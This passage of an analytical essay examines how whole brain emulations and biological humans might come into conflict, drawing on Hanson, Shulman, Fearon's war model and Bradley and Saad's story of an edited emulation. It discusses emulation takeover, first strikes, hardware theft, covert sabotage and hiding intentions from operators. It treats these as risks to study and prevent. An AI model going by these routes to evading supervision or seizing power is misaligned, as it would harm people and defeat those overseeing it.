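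If he is right, mixing lineages at work would also make war between them harder. An attack by one lineage on another would split every office where both worked and destroy the attackers' own employers. This protection would be weakest where one lineage ran a whole city. There, the loyalty that keeps its members at peace with one another could help them attack outsiders, much as rewarding teams of emulations for their results could encourage them to sabotage other teams.

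Hanson suggests that poverty would make war among emulations more likely, since most would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. But most would also be subjectively middle-aged or older, which he expects to make them more peaceful. Although they need not fear death as we do, they would still fear the destruction war brings.

He also expects most emulations to live in a few very large cities, which he thinks would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Two hundred countries form 19,900 pairs that could go to war, whereas five city-states form only ten. But if the five were equal in size, a war between any two would involve two-fifths of all emulations.

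*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, mentions possible conflicts between cities and between fast and slow emulations, as well as between rich and poor lineages. Caplan doubts that lineages would matter much. He expects emulations to be "robot-like" and to identify with their human owners' interests, so they would have little role in organising themselves. If so, whether they fought would depend mainly on the owners. Hanson extrapolates from human behaviour, and nobody knows how well those patterns would hold for people who can have a thousand copies running at once.

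### Inspectors who forget

The loyalty that makes a superorganism dangerous could also help it keep a promise. Two countries that want to ban a weapon often fail because neither trusts the other or wants foreign inspectors to learn its secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams of copies from both sides, which would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. The program would protect the copies from tampering and let all of them check the incoming data.

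Each inspector would have an independent way to warn the world about a violation. Apart from these warnings, the team could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could smuggle out secrets in code. After each inspection, the program would return the team to its saved state, so a country could show the inspectors everything, knowing that they would forget it unless they found a violation.

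Hanson describes a smaller version of the same idea. Two people each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed "safe". One copy shows the other its secret evidence, and the safe releases only a single yes or no, indicating whether the other copy found the evidence convincing. A general could use a safe to convince a rival that she was not preparing an attack, without revealing where her forces were.

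Both schemes require each side to be sure that the computer is running the program everyone has read, and that the inspectors are seeing what is there and not a convincing simulation of it. Inspectors who forget everything can't learn from being fooled, so if a country found a way to deceive a particular saved state, the same trick would probably work at every later inspection until someone changed the inspectors.

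A lineage could have a separate loyal copy watch each of the other residents. Shulman says such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. There might be very little fighting in the totalitarian state, but only because nobody could resist.

### The same average, a different risk

As with the earlier homicide figures, copying one person can make extreme outcomes more likely without changing the expected number of attacks. If 1,000 different people in an emergency each have an independent 1% chance of attacking, the expected number of attackers is 10. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%, but the chance that all of them attack is effectively zero.

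Suppose 1,000 copies of one person replace them, that person also has a 1% chance of attacking, and the copies always do the same thing. The expected number of attackers is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance that nobody attacks and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. With ten lineages of 100 copies each, if each lineage has a 1% chance of attacking and acts independently, there is about a 90% chance that nobody attacks and a 9% chance that exactly one lineage does.

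| Population | Expected attackers | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | 10 | Over 99.99% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10 lineages of 100 copies | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 lineage of 1,000 copies | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Which population is safest depends on how many attackers it takes to do lasting damage. If one attacker could destroy a city, the single lineage would be by far the safest. If the authorities could contain dozens of attackers but not hundreds, the 1,000 different people would be safest.

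Human institutions mostly rely on people acting independently. A bank may require two employees to open a vault because it is unlikely that both are thieves. If each independently has a 1% chance of being a thief, the chance that both are is 0.01%. If the employees are perfectly correlated copies, the chance that both are thieves is still 1%, so requiring a second one adds no protection.

Real copies would not behave in perfectly correlated ways, because they would have different experiences and small differences in their brains' activity would grow. The correlation would be highest among copies fresh from the same saved state who received the same message at the same moment. Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal, which is to reset them regularly to a saved state, would therefore also keep them correlated. A lineage that reset its soldiers every morning could rely on them to behave alike,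 but news that turned one soldier against their commanders might turn most of the others on the same day.

Copies are easier to test because they are so similar. After seven of Hofstadter's friends had replied, five of them defecting, he could have guessed the final split of 14 to 6, because people are alike enough for a small sample to be informative. Testers could learn even more about a lineage from a few of its copies, but only about how they respond to situations the testers thought of. To protect against other situations, an operator could use several lineages for important jobs, start copies from saves made on different dates, and avoid giving all of them the same alarming news at once.

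## When emulations and biological humans would fight

Emulations and biological humans might go to war even if testers found every lineage gentle. Governments that disliked violence have sometimes attacked a neighbour because it was growing stronger and they were afraid to wait. Emulations could multiply within months, so humans might have unusually good reason to fear waiting.

### Why a sincere promise might not be enough

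The political scientist James Fearon explained this kind of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is wasteful, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is that a side whose power is growing can't commit to keeping the deal once it is strong.

In a simplified version of his model, humans and emulations have to divide a resource worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the income from the world's data centres. If they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on, and the war costs humans c in whichever period it happens. Humans would win a war in the first period with probability p, but in the second with only a lower probability q, because the emulations will have multiplied by then.

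Humans who attack now can expect 2p − c. If they wait, a war in the second period would be worth only q − c to them, so the emulations need offer no more than that to keep the peace. The most that the emulations can offer today is the whole resource, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q − c, and humans gain by attacking now if

p > (1 + q) / 2.

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.55, so humans gain by attacking even if the emulations concede everything today. If the war costs 0.05, attacking is worth 1.55 to humans, compared with 1.05 for waiting.

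Suppose the emulations would also lose 0.05 by fighting, so they can expect 0.35 from war. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humans 1.6 and emulations 0.4. But humans can receive at most 1 today, so the emulations would have to hand over the other 0.6 tomorrow, when humans could get only 0.05 by threatening war. Even if the emulations intended to do so, a government responsible for millions of people might not want to rely on their goodwill.

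Humans would have no reason to attack if something guaranteed them at least 0.55 of tomorrow's resource, or if their chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, because they could then defend a large share themselves. So it matters how quickly power shifts. If the fall to 0.1 took many periods, humans might never lose enough in any one period to make war worthwhile.

A sufficiently destructive war would deter humans too. If c is greater than q, humans can't credibly threaten war in the second period, so waiting is worth 1. They then gain by attacking only if c is below 2p − 1, which is 0.6 in the example. People who relied on emulations to run hospitals and power grids might well lose more than that. But they would rely on emulations less at first, so an early attack would be the most tempting.

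The model's least realistic assumption is that humans are a single side. A government that destroyed its own emulations would give an advantage to any rival that kept them. The government might therefore be more likely to attack a rival's emulations than its own, and the war would then have humans and emulations on both sides.

### Who would strike first

In this example, humans attack first. Their attack might not look much like a war, since they could carry it out by cutting the power to a few buildings and erasing the backups. Bradley and Saad consider whether a company could justify destroying an emulation in this way as self-defence. They compare it to assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities, and add that people who knowingly created the danger have a weak claim to self-defence. Even if Bradley and Saad are right, their argument may not persuade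 frightened governments.

Emulations that expected such an attack might strike first, although they would have more reason than humans to be patient. Suppose that surprise would raise their chance of winning today from 0.2 to 0.3. Striking first would then be worth 0.55 to them after the cost of the war. If they wait, they get 0.35 if humans attack and 0.95 if humans don't, even after conceding everything today. If a is the chance that humans attack, waiting is better when

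0.35a + 0.95(1 − a) > 0.55,

which means when a is below two-thirds. So the emulations would have to be fairly sure of an attack before it made sense to start the war themselves. The danger is that each side's precautions would look to the other like preparations. If humans put explosives in the data centres as a safeguard, the emulations inside would have to raise their estimate of a.

Groups of emulations could fear one another in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records the views of a computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Eckersley thought that emulations with reason to fear a rival group might attack it first, and that such attacks could escalate in unexpected ways. Biological humans could suffer badly in such a war even if neither side was hostile to them.

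Eckersley also gave a reason to expect power to shift quickly. At present, a billionaire who is a poor leader will probably build a poor organisation, because money can't make employees share his goals. An emulation could spend its money on copies of itself that did share its goals and needed much less managing, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity. In the model, a group that suddenly gained money could lower q very fast, and its neighbours would know that it could.

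### Stolen machines and slow machines

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in CPU cycles (units of processor work). If cycles are easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

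Theft matters this much because emulations need computing time to live and can also use it to make soldiers. If each hostile emulation steals enough hardware for r new copies a day, and defenders recover a fraction d of the stolen hardware, the hostile population is multiplied by 1 + r − d each day. With r at 0.2 and d at 0.1, it grows by 10% a day and doubles about once a week, so one emulation could become a million in about five months. Raising d to 0.3 while r stays the same makes the population shrink by 10% a day and soon disappear. A modest difference in security could therefore determine whether a single criminal emulation causes minor or catastrophic harm.

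The forum post *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* calls one of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios, *The Attacker Always Wins*, intriguing and disturbing. If attackers always won, no lineage could rely on keeping its machines, and the safest course might be to seize a neighbour's first. Promises would offer little protection, because even an emulation that meant to keep its word might lose its hardware to one that didn't. The post adds that a capable non-human AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation fairly easily.

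Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. More recently, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, or their equivalent. The emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed.

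At those prices, one emulation would cost about $175 million to $700 million a year, and a million would cost more than the world economy produces. A thief would have to take over an entire large data centre to run a copy or two, and the owners would notice. Humans would have years to write laws, inspect hardware and learn how emulations behaved. If emulation arrived only after computing had become a million times cheaper, the same data centre could hold a million or more copies, and the first lineage could fill it as soon as it got access.

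Hanson had reached a similar conclusion twenty years earlier. He argued that a delay would let computers and other supporting technology improve, so the change would be more sudden and more likely to cause military and social instability.

This is a good argument for preferring slow hardware, but a weaker one for hurrying to develop emulations. Research that brought forward complete emulations would also bring forward partial ones, which some people consider more dangerous. It may also be impossible to hurry enough. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, emulation will probably take decades unless more general AI arrives first and speeds up the work.

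Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If a thousand scans were already on file when researchers worked out how to run them, a thousand people could be emulated at about the same time, and no single donor's copies would have a long head start. This should make a takeover by one lineage less likely. But it could also make the change more sudden for biological humans, so whether this order is safer depends on the scenario.

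Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about secrecy also depends on security. If the computers that run emulations are secure, publishing the methods should make the world safer, presumably because no single government or company could monopolise the technology. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publishing may be more dangerous, because it would give thieves the means to use what they steal. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards the first view and tentatively recommend open research and free software.

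### Would emulations respect human property?

In *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy, 1994), Hanson asks what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everyone else's property. He compares this to our children refusing to pay for our pensions, or short people killing all the tall people tonight. He argues that most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated, but that they seldom try. Short people know that if they killed the tall people, blond people might be next, and they also have close friends who are tall.

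Property matters so much in Hanson's future because biological humans would live on it. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in firms that lent to emulations could stop working and still get richer. The schoolteacher's brother might live on dividends from a company that thousands of emulations owed money for their hardware, so his income would depend on their continuing to pay. But emulations would own property too, and the same courts would protect it. If emulations cancelled the brother's shares because he was biological, members of a small lineage might reasonably wonder whether a large one would cancel their shares too.

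The strength of this argument depends on how much humans own. If humans own 5% of all wealth, emulations could increase their own wealth by only about 5% by seizing it, and they would lose more than that if the seizure did even moderate damage to trust in contracts. If humans own 90%, emulations could multiply their wealth by ten by seizing it. At first, humans would own nearly everything, but emulations would be too weak to take it. The danger would come later, if emulations became strong enough to win while humans still owned most of the wealth.

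*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Scientific American's review of Hanson's later book, argues that he is too optimistic. In its view, very clever emulations should be able to find a way to take all the income from biological humans, who would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. Emulations could do this without a war or even a crime, for example by outbidding humans for land, voting for taxes on dividends, or selling people investments they couldn't understand. Most of this would harm humans without being aggressive, but humans who saw it coming might fight to prevent it.

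The comparison with height may also make the precedent look more worrying than it is. No clear line separates tall people from everyone else, so people of middling height would have reason to worry if others started killing the tall. The line between biological humans and emulations is much clearer. Colonial governments often protected their settlers' property while taking land from the people who already lived there, and settlers kept trusting the courts. Emulations might likewise seize human property and still believe their own was safe.

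Hanson partly anticipated this. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures, and that slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to "space, the seas, or the attic", taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. But he also advised that politicians who had to act should tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who lost out. A tax that satisfied those people would be hard to set without seeming especially heavy to an upload who was still paying for her own brain.

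High speed would also make integration hard. Fast emulations would probably spend their time with one another, which Hanson's own observation suggests would make violence more likely. They might also coordinate much better than short people, especially if many of them belonged to a superorganism.

If Hanson is right about property, emulations would keep paying humans in order to protect themselves, which would provide the guarantee missing from Fearon's model. But humans would have to be confident of this before they lost the power to attack, and an analogy with short people may not make them confident enough.

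### Docile servants

All of this assumes that emulations would own things and make agreements. Caplan expects most of them to be effectively slaves "with little human personality". In a 2016 post he argued that people feel little sympathy for anything they don't see as human, so neither they nor their laws would protect emulations. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could choose docile people. He thought the only selfish reason left not to enslave workers would then be that employers don't know what each worker can do.

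Copying would solve that problem. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and record what they achieved. The employer could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain unless it did equally well. Caplan saw no reason for humans to lose control afterwards, since treating emulations well would cost more as their numbers grew. He thought organised rebellion unlikely because people would have bred emulations for docility, like farm animals. He also doubted that emulations would be conscious, and said that if they weren't, this would be wonderful for humans.

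Caplan's first two reasons are plausible. People have often denied rights to beings who plainly wanted them, and whoever makes the first emulations will have enormous power over them. But the threats of torture are hard to reconcile with the docility, because workers who are content to serve wouldn't need to be threatened, and any who did would have a motive to escape. For the threats to work, an emulation would also have to behave as if it feels pain, and it would then presumably behave as if it resented the pain too.

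Peter McCluskey, who commented on the post, doubted that owners could watch their workers closely enough. If an owner checked once a day, an ordinary emulation would go three or four subjective years between inspections. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, where slavery would not have worked well. The fastest managers might go thousands of years between inspections. He expected firms under such distant control to lose to firms that gave their managers more freedom, or to companies that emulations started for themselves.

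This is a serious objection for jobs that require judgement, because an owner who can't understand the work can't tell when someone is doing it badly on purpose. It matters less for simple jobs, where software can count the output. An owner could also have some emulations supervise others, but would then need a way to check the supervisors.

The peace in Caplan's future could last a long time and then end suddenly. The owners would have no habit of bargaining with emulations and would share no courts with them. The emulations would have run the owners' businesses for subjective centuries, so if they ever wanted to rebel, they would know far more about those businesses than the owners did.

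### Resentful citizens

Roger Dearnaley takes nearly the opposite view in *3. Uploading*. He argues that an upload would be as upset as you or I to find itself a slave or a second-class citizen. People who expected such treatment would not agree to upload unless it was their only chance of escaping death, and they would campaign for uploads' rights while still alive. Dearnaley concludes that societies should either forbid uploading or give uploads rights as close to human rights as possible.

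In reply to a comment on the post, he added that oppression gets more dangerous as technology improves, because a few angry people with technical skill can do a lot of damage. The commenter thought this might not apply to uploads, since whoever ran them could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often.

The commenter is right only if the operator finds the troublemakers in time. The operator will soon power down an emulation that shouts at its manager, but one that quietly adds a flaw to a power station's software might finish its work and retire before anyone notices. Powering down the troublemakers would also teach the other emulations to hide their feelings.

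Dearnaley's own proposals could cause some of the resentment he warns about. He doesn't trust uploads with superhuman abilities, so he suggests either forbidding most of those abilities or attaching conditions to them. An upload that wanted to run faster or upgrade its mind might have to give up its mental privacy, let others modify it to care more about people, or accept close supervision by a more intelligent AI. Each condition is a reasonable precaution, but an upload whose government read its thoughts and not those of its biological neighbours might well feel like a second-class citizen.

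He would also give each donor one vote, shared among all of the donor's copies. A million copies of the schoolteacher would then each have a millionth of a vote, and might ask why they should obey laws in which they had almost no say. But if every copy had a full vote, anyone who could afford enough hardware could win an election by copying the right person. Biological humans and lineages with only a few copies would have good reason to resist that.

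### What Emma would have to forgive

In a story in Bradley and Saad's paper, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind tries to make an emulation named Emma obedient. The company doesn't assume that emulations will be docile, as in Caplan's argument, or that they will have rights, as in Dearnaley's. It erases Emma's memory, adjusts her parameters, and makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until the thought stops coming. If she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief so that she won't fight back.

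At first Emma says she would like to leave, and the company's security measures stop her when she tries. Later she seldom tries. OpenMind exposes her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether suffering turns her against people. At first it does, but further editing mostly removes the problem. The company also gives her an aversion to examining her own values. This stage takes about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Many copies then spend about ten billion subjective years in simulated worlds with apparent chances to conspire and overthrow humanity.

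Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten ways in which a company could wrong Emma, an emulation, while making her safe. These wrongs include creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, deceiving her, confining her, making her work without pay and denying her a vote. They argue that making a mind like hers safe would probably involve treating it terribly, so nobody should create one until someone finds a better way. They don't conclude that Emma would rebel.

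The list also includes most of the things that have made people revolt. OpenMind gives Emma a powerful motive for rebellion and then relies on editing to stop her from acting on it. She is safe if the editing works, but if it fails for a few copies, those copies will have more reason to attack humans than an emulation nobody had mistreated.

We can estimate how reliable the editing would have to be. A million copies running 1,000 times faster than humans live through a billion subjective years in one calendar year. If copies rebel on average once every ten million subjective years, there will be 100 rebellions a year. Suppose instead that the finished Emma got through ten billion subjective years of realistic tests without rebelling. By the rule used earlier for provocation tests, we could be 95% confident that her rate was below three rebellions per ten billion subjective years, or about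 one every three calendar years across all the copies. This bound would apply only to situations like those in the tests, so it would not cover her discovering what OpenMind had done to her unless the company had tested that too.

OpenMind could defend itself by arguing that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they all feared. Humans and emulations would together make a similar mistake if humans attacked because they expected betrayal and emulations attacked because they expected destruction, even if each side was acting sensibly on its own.

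### What captives have done

History shows how people have responded to servitude, though not how emulations would. Revolt was dangerous on slave ships, because the crews had guns and chains and failure often meant death. In *The Costs of Coercion* (2001), the historians Stephen Behrendt, David Eltis and David Richardson studied how often captives revolted anyway. Most voyages had no recorded revolt, and most revolts failed, but revolts were common enough for captains to pay for extra crew and weapons. The historians argue that this expense made the slave trade smaller than it would otherwise have been, so even failed revolts kept some people from being shipped across the Atlantic.

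This counts against the idea that people stop resisting once resistance is nearly hopeless. An accurate emulation of an ordinary person would share those captives' human tendencies and would also remember being free. But an operator could select emulations for docility from a million candidates and return a rebel to its state before it became angry, and captains had neither option. Emulations are also less likely to resist on impulse, because someone can switch them off before they reach a weapon.

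On the other hand, captives on a ship did not run the ship. Enslaved people on land had more opportunities for quiet resistance, and many worked slowly, broke tools or ran away. Emulations would probably find these methods easier than open revolt. It would be hard to catch an emulation that worked at half speed for a subjective month, or to recover a copy that an emulation had sent to a friendly country.

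The most successful slave revolt began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where nearly nine in ten people were enslaved. It led to the independence of Haiti in 1804. The rebels were helped by their numbers and by the French Revolution, which had divided the free population. Emulations could outnumber their owners by much more than nine to one, and human governments might be just as divided. Slave owners in Saint-Domingue also depended on the people they were trying to control, as owners of emulations would.

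### When unequal groups fight

Emulations could have grievances without being slaves, so evidence about unequal groups is also relevant. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch compared ethnic groups around the world, estimating each group's wealth from economic output in the area where it lived. Groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight a civil war than groups near the average. Earlier research had mostly measured inequality between individuals and found no clear link with civil war.

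Inequality between groups may be more likely to lead to fighting than inequality between individuals. A poor man who lives among rich and poor people of every background may blame bad luck. If nearly everyone like him is poor and nearly everyone unlike him is rich, he has a clear target and many potential allies. Emulations and biological humans would differ in speed, income and legal status, so it would be obvious who belonged to which group.

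The finding about rich groups is relevant too, because emulations could be poor individually but rich as a group. Each copy might earn barely enough to pay for its hardware, while all the copies together produced most of the world's wealth. They could resent human investors for taking part of their wages, as poor groups have, and also resent a human government for spending their taxes on people who didn't work, as rich groups have. Humans might be the richer group at first but later become poorer than the emulations.

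These are averages, and most unequal groups are at peace in any given year. The groups in the study also had homelands, and some wanted to separate from the country that ruled them. Emulations spread across thousands of data centres would have no obvious territory to fight over, but they would if they lived in a few large cities, as Hanson expects. Scientific American points out that a few large bombs could then destroy almost all the emulations, which would make it more tempting for humans to attack early.

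### Which rights should come first?

Giving emulations rights would remove many of their reasons to rebel. But it could also frighten humans into attacking, because emulations that could own hardware, vote and copy themselves freely would gain power faster. In Fearon's model, these rights might lower q and make humans more likely to start a war.

Rights to refuse work, appeal against deletion and report torture to an inspector would give emulations fewer reasons to hate their owners, while adding little to their power to fight. A right to unlimited copying would give them much more power. A cautious government could grant the protective rights as soon as emulations existed, and limit copying until humans had firm guarantees about their own property and safety.

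Emulations would then need a guarantee too. A government that promised them full rights in twenty years could break its promise, and emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would by then have waited 20,000 subjective years. The government could make the promise more believable by granting rights in stages and letting emulations sit on the courts that enforced the schedule. Running emulations more slowly in the meantime would shorten their subjective wait and give humans longer to learn whether they could live with emulations.
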